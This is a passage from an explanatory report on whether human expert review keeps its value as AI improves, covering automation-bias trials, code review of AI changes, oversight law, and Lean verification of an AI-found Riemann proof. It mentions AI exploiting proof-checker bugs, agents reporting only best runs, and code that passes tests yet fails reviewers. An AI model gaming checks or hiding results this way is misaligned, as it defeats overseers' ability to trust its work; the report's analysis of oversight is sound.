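| Checker | Skill kept | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails |
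|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% |

In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the best checker stops setting aside routine work for practice, and its people become little better than untrained ones. The model uses illustrative numbers, and Gan and Gan did not observe any real organisation, so the 21.5% is not an estimate of how often a real team would fail.

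The model does show that none of this requires carelessness. In the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%, even though checkers in the model are unavailable a fifth of the time. During outages, however, the first organisation misses 41.3% of errors and the second misses 23.0%. The first starts retraining as soon as its checker fails, and after ten periods its detection rate is only about six points behind the second's.

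The value of skill also depends on how long outages last. With the middle checker, if outages tend to continue once they start, a first unit of skill is worth more than twice as much during an outage as while the checker works. If the chance of an outage doesn't depend on whether there was one in the previous period, that unit is worth the same whether or not the checker is working. An organisation that expects long outages therefore has a reason to value skill, and it won't see that reason in its everyday results.

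As in Catalini and colleagues' model, it matters who bears the harm from mistakes. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails. Organisations can also make up for lost skill by flagging work more readily. With the best checker, accepting false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises detection at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6%.

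### Where the substitution result fails

Whether better checking lowers the value of skill depends partly on the limit on false alarms. Gan and Gan prove that in their model it always does if reviewers may wrongly reject more than about 2.3% of sound work. Under a stricter limit, skill and a weak checker can be complements. With a limit of 1%, for example, the threshold rises to 2.326, and one unit of skill raises detection by 8.0 points without a checker but by 9.1 points with a checker of strength 1. Neither skill nor the checker alone provides enough evidence to push many faulty pieces over such a high threshold, so each makes the other more useful. They stop being complements once the checker can catch half the errors without skilled help.

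The result can also fail if human and automated evidence can't simply be added together. Some tools produce output that only an expert can interpret, so a better tool may be worth more to a skilled person. Gan and Gan suggest testing people with and without the checker. If the checker adds more to d′² for people who did better without it, skill and the checker may be complements. If human skill were useful only during outages, improving how well the checker performs when it is working would not by itself make skill less valuable.

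Perhaps the most important assumption is that the checker is equally good at finding every error of the kind in question. Suppose instead that one error in ten is undetectable to the best checker, and that experts find those errors as often as they would without a checker. A skill of 2.46 then raises overall detection by about 4.2 points instead of 0.48, and output has to grow only about ninefold, not 77-fold, to restore the total value of skill. However, experts who trust the checker might not look for those errors, and then their skill would add much less.

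## Whether a human check improves the result

In Gan and Gan's model, a reviewer's skill can lose most of its value but can never make a decision worse, because the reviewer always gives the automated checker's evidence the right weight. Real reviewers don't always weigh evidence correctly, so they accept some wrong answers from AI and reject some right ones, as an operator does when overruling a more accurate computer. When their review makes results worse on average, their skill at checking is worth little, even if they know the work well.

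### Accepting wrong answers

Psychologists have two terms for relying too much on a machine. *Complacency* means checking it too little, usually because other tasks compete for attention. *Automation bias* means accepting its advice without properly weighing other evidence. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both to how people divide their attention, and found both in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

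In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and saw suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
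|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. These figures don't predict what would happen in clinical practice, because no hospital would knowingly use a system that was wrong 30% of the time.

Training doctors about AI may not help much either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered suggestions without errors scored 84.9% on average. Those offered suggestions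 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the second group would have done better without it.

Real AI mistakes may do less damage than planted ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but pathologists switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in only 12 of those 120. One possible reason is that AI tends to make mistakes on cases that people also find hard, so the pathologist often has no right answer to give up.

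Two other findings are more worrying for anyone who relies on expert review. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to AI more as its output became harder to check. If reviewers do the same, they will be least careful with the work that most needs an expert. Better AI can also lead people to try less. In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, which Margondai and colleagues summarise, recruiters with a high-quality AI system evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

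### Rejecting right answers

Experts also make the opposite mistake of trusting AI too little. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, about three-quarters of studies on "algorithm aversion" have found that people override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. In a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own judgment, overlooking the problem of correlated errors that Goldman uses Bayes' rule to warn about.

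Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI, and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations.

| The person and AI together, compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The person, in tasks where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI, in tasks where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

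On average, people did better with AI than without it, but when the AI was the stronger partner, adding a person made the results worse. Margondai and colleagues point out that most of these experiments predate today's language models, that many used simple classifiers, and that the results varied enormously. But AI is now the stronger partner in far more tasks than it was then, so if the pattern still holds, the last row of the table matters most.

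### Trials with doctors

The pattern has broadly continued in medicine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

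*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In a 2025 trial on deciding how to treat patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, diagnosis improved whether doctors saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted by Medical Economics, also found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI.

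The benefit also depends on the user's expertise. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists.

Trials with written cases are a hard test for doctors because the AI reads the same text they do. In a clinic, a doctor can also examine the patient, notice that they seem frightened or confused, and ask about something missing from the notes. The trials show whether doctors reason better than AI from the same facts, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a doctor with extra facts can improve on the AI.

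### When a less accurate reviewer helps

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI system's answer and its sources, and could then change their own answers. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 cases, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have been more accurate if they had copied its answers.

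Compared with copying the AI, the doctors gained 31 cases by keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. But they lost 61 by not adopting the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong, and another 6 by abandoning a right answer that the AI shared. The net loss was 36 cases. A doctor who always knew which of the two answers to trust would have got 692 cases right, or 94%. In 48 cases the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, so the doctors had something to add, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, and the doctors often couldn't tell when their own answer was the better one.

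The sources that the AI cited were supposed to help with this. When the AI was wrong and the doctors saw no support for its answer in the sources, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source did support the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The doctors judged the support themselves, so the cases with apparent support may have been more confusing. The result is still a reason for caution about AI answers that come with evidence, because a citation to a medical paper may seem to settle whether an answer is right without actually doing so, unlike multiplying the proposed factors of RSA-896.

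The rule behind these counts is simple. Suppose a reviewer overrules the AI in N cases. Let r be the share of those cases in which the reviewer's answer is right, and a the share in which the AI's was. The number of right answers then changes by

N × (r − a).

When an AI and a human reviewer disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so the reviewer improves the result if they are right in more than half of the cases they overrule. The reviewer's accuracy on the other cases doesn't matter.

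Suppose an AI system checks 1,000 scans for tumours and gets 900 right. A radiologist working alone would get 800 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 260 scans. For 40 of those, the radiologist has an earlier scan of the same patient that the AI never saw, and with its help gets 30 of the 40 right.

| When the radiologist overrules the AI | AI errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Total right |
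|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Only with an earlier scan that settles their view | 30 | 10 | 920 |
| At every disagreement | 80 | 180 | 800 |

The same radiologist, who is less accurate than the AI, adds 20 right answers in one arrangement and loses 100 in another. To help, the radiologist needs information that the AI lacks and has to accept the AI's answer in the other 220 disagreements. That is hard, because the radiologist thinks the AI is wrong in all of them. Relying on information the AI lacks could also let a hospital escape what Bainbridge called the impossible task, since the radiologist no longer has to judge the same scan better than the AI.

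If the hospital gives the earlier scans to the AI, the radiologist may have nothing left to add. On the other hand, the count weights all mistakes equally, although a missed tumour may matter far more to the hospital than a false alarm.

### Code that passes its tests

In software, reviewers can know things that the automatic check leaves out. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it, know how its parts fit together and which habits keep the code readable, most of which the tests don't cover.

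METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in which a change counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. The maintainers didn't know which changes AI had written. Some of the changes they turned down had poor style, but others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem.

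Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the same projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. After adjusting for this, METR found that the share of AI changes the maintainers would accept was about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed.

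METR doesn't present this as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. The 68% figure also means that experts rejected about a third of the work that their own projects had once accepted, so some of their objections to AI's work are probably matters of taste or chance. OpenAI notes that tests can also be too strict and reject acceptable solutions, because developers write them to confirm one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. METR looked for this and found it in only one of 27 problems.

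More recent figures cover stronger models but use a different measure. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning their standards into written criteria. One criterion is that a good solution fixes a bug in both places it occurs, even if the request mentions only one. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These are weighted scores, not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept, and a solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero. Cognition also sells a coding agent. Still, the scores suggest that the best models of late 2026 often fall short of standards that experts care about but the request doesn't spell out.

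The benchmark also weakens the case for continued human review. Cognition can reuse the developers' criteria to grade each new model. While auditing the tasks, one of its AI agents also found a security hole in code that the maintainers of a real project had accepted.

METR paid its maintainers to review, but ordinary practice can be much more casual. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 public pull requests by people who used Anthropic's coding tool. The person who opened the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases, and nobody else had approved it in 90%. The typical wait was under half an hour. Many of these people were working on their own projects, and they may have read the code before merging it, but nobody independent had checked it.

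This makes acceptance a poor measure of quality in such projects. Hua compared how often developers' changes were merged when they could use Claude Fable 5 and during the 19 days when a US export order cut off their access. The rates differed by only 1.4 percentage points, which could be chance. But developers in the study were already merging more than 90% of their changes before Fable 5 was released, so the merge rate had little room to rise however much the code improved.

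### Research that its own authors rejected

A human verdict may matter more for open research questions, because nobody can write a test suite for them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra computing power for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering without help, including repairing broken computing environments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. One result got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

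One question was how to detect when a model's input data no longer resembles its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". The code ran and the agent had checked its statistics, so a mechanical check would have passed the work.

However, an AI reviewer that the agent consulted had made the same objection, that the failure of six hand-picked statistics doesn't prove that nothing would work. The AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed the fatal ones alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The experts mostly contributed a sense of which faults mattered, which is part of domain judgment but a narrower part than finding the faults.

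The study is also limited because its graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. It covered only two papers, and both were bad, so it is unclear whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but stronger models now exist.

These graders also had the unusual advantage of having spent months on the same question. Most reviewers depend on what the agent's developers show them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Without these, an expert who suspects that an agent ran an experiment many times and reported the best result cannot confirm it.

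### Laws that require a human

Many governments require a person to oversee automated decisions. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in 2022 and, as Margondai and colleagues report, concluded that people largely can't do what the policies require. Green added that these policies can make flawed systems seem legitimate and give the public a false sense of security. In a 2024 paper, Fink applies the same argument to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including some in medicine, hiring and credit scoring.

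Article 14 names automation bias and requires developers to supply their systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of it, understand the system's limits and override its output. The trial in Pakistan is a reason to doubt that awareness is enough, because its doctors had taken a course on evaluating AI and still followed bad advice.

The main replies accept Green's evidence and ask for better oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that an auditor could tick a box confirming that the overseer has been told about automation bias, without learning whether the overseer catches any errors. They suggest also testing overseers in realistic conditions, to see whether they notice bad outputs and correct them accurately. Margondai and colleagues want the law to set standards for results, such as the share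 of errors that people detect, and propose measuring it by planting errors. Such a test should also count the right answers that reviewers overturn, because otherwise the radiologist who overrules the AI at every disagreement would score well.

For some identifications of people, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify the result separately. This protects against one person's carelessness better than against automation bias, because both people may defer to the same suggestion. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer might help, though the dermatologists did that and still abandoned correct answers.

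Another reply is that oversight covers more than single decisions. Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to stop the system. Someone who notices that a system has begun rejecting every applicant from one town can reasonably switch it off, even if they would be worse than the system at judging individual applications. None of the experiments with doctors or radiologists measured people's ability to notice such a problem and stop the system.

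Testing oversight properly is expensive, and Langer and colleagues doubt that results from one setting would apply to another. They also leave open how often to repeat the tests. An update to the AI could change which mistakes it makes, so a reviewer who had learned to catch the earlier mistakes might miss new ones.

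## Checks a computer can run by fixed rules

A *mechanical check*, which a computer runs by fixed rules, treats all work alike, whoever or whatever produced it. Unlike a human reviewer, it does not depend on knowing what mistakes an AI system tends to make. Multiplying the factors of RSA-896 is a very simple example. Mechanical checks are the hardest case for premise 4, that AI cannot supply the evaluation itself, because they need no judge, human or artificial. In November 2026, they confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in about a day, although nobody had read it.

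### How a proof assistant works

A *formal proof* includes every step, even those that a written proof skips because a trained reader can fill them in. As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, it goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people normally leave the checking to a program called a proof assistant. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians.

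A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, determines what counts as proved. If it has accepted "A" and "if A, then B", for example, it will accept "B". It rejects any step that its rules don't allow, so a person or an AI system can come up with the steps in any way. Anyone who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whoever wrote a proof, or even understand the argument. The idea is about fifty years old. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes how Robin Milner designed a programming language that could keep the kernel secure from the rest of the program.

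Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In both cases people had already written an ordinary proof that experts accepted, but no such proof existed for the Riemann hypothesis.

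### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

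The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, with over 100,000 definitions that people have checked.) The communities used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), posted on the blog Xena eight days before the announcement. The formal statement must be right, the code must compile, it must prove that statement, and the proof must not depend on a fault in the checker.

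The statement needed the most mathematical judgment, although it is only one line long. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

This line was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it, which also formalised much of the theory around the zeta function. A small mistake in such a line could matter a great deal. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so the library must assign one. If that value were 0, a version that left out "s ≠ 1" would be false for a reason that has nothing to do with prime numbers. The kernel would not detect the mistake, because a statement can be well formed without being the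 one its author meant. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns users about this.

Buzzard's example shows how a formally correct proof can address the wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A careless Lean version might use "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. An AI system asked to settle it could return a valid proof that "Fermat's Last Theorem" is false, and the kernel would correctly accept it.

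Compiling the code means having Lean process every file without errors, which requires computing power more than mathematical expertise. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, including Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to run the checks. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors.

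Although the proof was found with Claude, Claude's only role in checking it was to run the checking programs. Sutherland published the files and instructions that other people need to repeat the checks without Claude.

The third criterion matters because someone could easily redefine a term or slip in an assumption somewhere in 17 million lines. The communities made a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Sutherland also found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that the 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official copies. People had to know how a flawed proof could pass, but they had built most of that knowledge into the tools beforehand.

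Not every formal proof would pass this test. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 results with code, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said the code did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" on such a paper could easily think the check covered more than it did.

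### Who checks the checker?

The last criterion concerns the kernel, which is a computer program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. So did an out-of-date version of nanoda, an independently written checker. De Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the report. He argues that independent checkers still work, because it took two unrelated bugs to let the false proof through. Paulson is more sceptical, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

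The Bayes' rule calculation with two checkers assumed that their mistakes were independent. That assumption is weaker if an AI system can search for a proof that gets past both. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked, but thought the risk serious enough to want a better checker.

Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and its proof under heavy supervision from Breitner, who had spent weeks on an earlier design before abandoning it as too slow. The guarantee assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle undermine the guarantee. The compiler that turns con-leche into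 a working program could also have bugs, so Breitner made a second version in another programming language.

Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof in just over three minutes on Sutherland's machine. An older version had declined to check it because that version didn't support a type of definition the proof used. Someone had to recognize that this was not a rejection, which takes knowledge of the software rather than number theory.

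### What was left for the experts

Experts did almost all of this work before the proof existed, and they can reuse it. They vetted the statement, decided what to check and built the checkers. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 794 modules of the shorter version compiled and that six kernels accepted it, in a five-hour run. Its theorem statements were identical to the original ones, so nobody had to vet them again.

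The same would be true of a hundredth proof. In Gan's formula, the share that computers can check is close to 1 for proofs of a statement that experts have already vetted, so more proofs create no more work for expert checkers. Premise 4 is therefore false for this kind of work, so the first conclusion also fails, at least for checking.

That leaves the *specification*, the exact statement of what the work must achieve. It is usually much smaller than the work, and people can reuse it, like an answer key. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that researchers can reuse the definitions and intermediate results in Lean's library forever, so Lean becomes easier to use as more people contribute.

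The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case, though, because it is an old problem and Mathlib already had every definition it needed. Some other statements need far more, as Buzzard's figures from November 2026 show.

| Statement | Lines of definitions needed beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis | None |
| The classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 |
| The Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 |

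The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. AI wrote the definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the harder ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes some sense, because if a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and a valid proof should not exist. But if the definitions let too much onto the list, the theorem could be true and still be weaker than intended. Finding that kind of mistake still takes someone who knows what the definitions are supposed to mean.

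### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow was readable. One about the related Navier–Stokes equations was technically readable but needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean, and Tao expected it to take some time to digest, though it helped that there was a human author to ask.

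Mathematicians have begun working to understand the proof. Rubinstein used several AI systems to write a 265-page draft guide to it. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other claims stated in more classical terms, but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, according to Torres.

A readable version will also need its own check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show how an AI system can turn a wrong written proof into a correct formal one. They gave ChatGPT a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0. When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean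 accepted the result. The formal proof showed that the theorem was true, but not that the written argument was sound. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations and its Lean code. They say that Lean has not checked the paper's argument, but they do not say that the paper is wrong.

How much the lack of understanding matters depends on what a proof is for. Hales values the reliability of mathematics and its use to science, and a formal proof provides both even if no one understands it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a common view that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal of human understanding, and proposes giving academic credit for explanations that make a result feel natural. Tao wants mathematicians to care less about being first to solve a problem and more about explaining results and finding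 the right proof. Lance Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), describes researchers who instead now use Lean to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form others can follow.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them insight. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, says its rules require mathematicians to understand and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). These are reasonable views about what mathematicians should value, but they don't support premise 4, because someone who uses the theorem to show that an algorithm is fast only needs it to be true. Understanding may still help checking indirectly, because people who understand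 a subject are most likely to notice when a statement lacks a condition such as "s ≠ 1".

### Software with a proof and software with tests

The same methods work on programs. Lean's website gives the example of binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. Programmers often set the boundaries of such a search off by one, which makes it skip a number. A short proof in Lean shows that, for any sorted list, if the search reports that a number is missing, it is missing.

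Tests can't give the same assurance, because they try only some of the possible inputs. A program that takes just two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. A computer that ran a billion tests a second for a year would cover about one in 10²² of them. Bun's test suite, with over a million assertions, missed 19 regressions.

But a proof only covers the properties stated in the specification. The theorem about binary search would also be true of a useless program that always claimed to have found the number, because that program would never report a number missing. It takes a second theorem to show that the number is really at the reported position, and a third to show that the search is fast, if speed matters. None of these theorems would detect the poor style that led maintainers to reject code that passed its tests.

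Companies already use this kind of verification where they can say exactly what the software should do. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists examples in Microsoft's cryptography and in Amazon's system for deciding who may access what. Breitner's second checker may be the most interesting comparison with Bun. AI translated con-leche into Rust, and Breitner then used a verification tool to prove that the new version followed the original's checking algorithm. Sumner had tests and reviewers for a similar job, but no proof. A proof for Bun would be much harder to get, because nobody has written down everything a JavaScript runtime is supposed to do. The specification could require the new version to behave the same as the old one, but that would preserve the old version's bugs.

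### Work without an agreed specification

In most other fields, computers can check parts of the work but not whether the whole of it is good.

| Work | What a computer could check | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A prescription | The dose is within the limits and the drug doesn't clash with the patient's others | Whether this patient should take the drug at all |
| A lesson | Pupils' scores on a set test | Whether they learned something that lasts |
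| A tax policy | The revenue it would raise if nobody changed their behaviour | How people would respond, and who ought to pay |

The checks in the middle column are useful. A computer that compares every prescription with a table of safe doses will probably catch mistakes that a tired doctor would miss, and pharmacologists only have to write the table once. But the difficult part of each job is in the last column.

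A specification may depend on facts nobody has yet. In Bastani's experiment, the unrestricted chatbot would have passed a mechanical check of practice scores, but it left pupils worse off in the later exam. Discovering that practice scores were the wrong measure required testing the pupils again later, whereas mathematicians could find a missing "s ≠ 1" by reading one line carefully.

People also disagree about what they want. Two economists can accept the same forecast of a tax's effects and still disagree about whether the tax is fair. Of two patients with the same illness, one may choose a longer life and the other a more comfortable one. A computer could check a treatment plan against either patient's wishes if someone had stated them precisely, but patients often work out what they want only while talking to the doctor.

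## AI systems that judge other AI systems

An *AI judge* is a model that grades or criticises work, often the work of another model. People judge lessons, treatment plans and tax policies without an exact specification, and an AI judge may be able to do so too. It can apply a loose standard that no mechanical check could, such as "the advice should suit the patient's circumstances". The objection to premise 4 therefore also applies to work that mechanical checks can't assess, where AI judges might replace experts or help non-experts judge well.

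### Grading, criticising and debating

The simplest method is to have a model grade work against a *rubric*, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 conversations from HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of health questions, for use in Japan. The judge reads a conversation, a model's reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. It then does the same for each of the other criteria, about 13 per conversation. Some criteria describe mistakes and carry negative points. The score is

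points for all the criteria the reply meets / the most points a reply could earn.

Suppose a rubric gives 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 6 for warning them not to drive, and takes away 5 for recommending the wrong drug. A reply that does all three scores 10/15, or 0.67.

A model can also write a critique and leave the verdict to a person, who reads the work and checks each alleged fault.

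In a debate, two models argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each makes its case and replies to the other's, usually for a fixed number of rounds. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, then picks an answer. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. It depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some support for this. Models were most persuasive when they argued for the answer they had given as their own view, although their arguments for the other side were sometimes more elaborate.

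### How closely AI graders agree with experts

Experts disagree with each other, so a fair test of an AI grader is whether it agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. OpenAI ran such a test on office work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), using tasks from 44 occupations that took professionals seven hours on average. Other professionals compared pieces of work without labels showing which came from AI, spending over an hour on each comparison. A grader based on GPT-5 made the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures count half an agreement when only one side called a tie.

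The five-point gap is larger than it sounds, because tossing a coin would give 50% agreement. Above that baseline, the AI grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, mostly for practical reasons such as the grader's lack of internet access. More seriously, the grader agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's most capable models, perhaps because models tend to rate output like their own more highly.

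Newer tests cover other fields. Hisada and colleagues had two doctors decide whether replies met the criteria, settled the doctors' disagreements in a further review, and compared nine AI graders with the final decisions. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared AI judges with clinically trained experts on the quality of emotional support. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used answers to questions about culture. The measures differ, so results in the table can be compared only within a row.

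| Test | Measure | AI with human graders | Human graders with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
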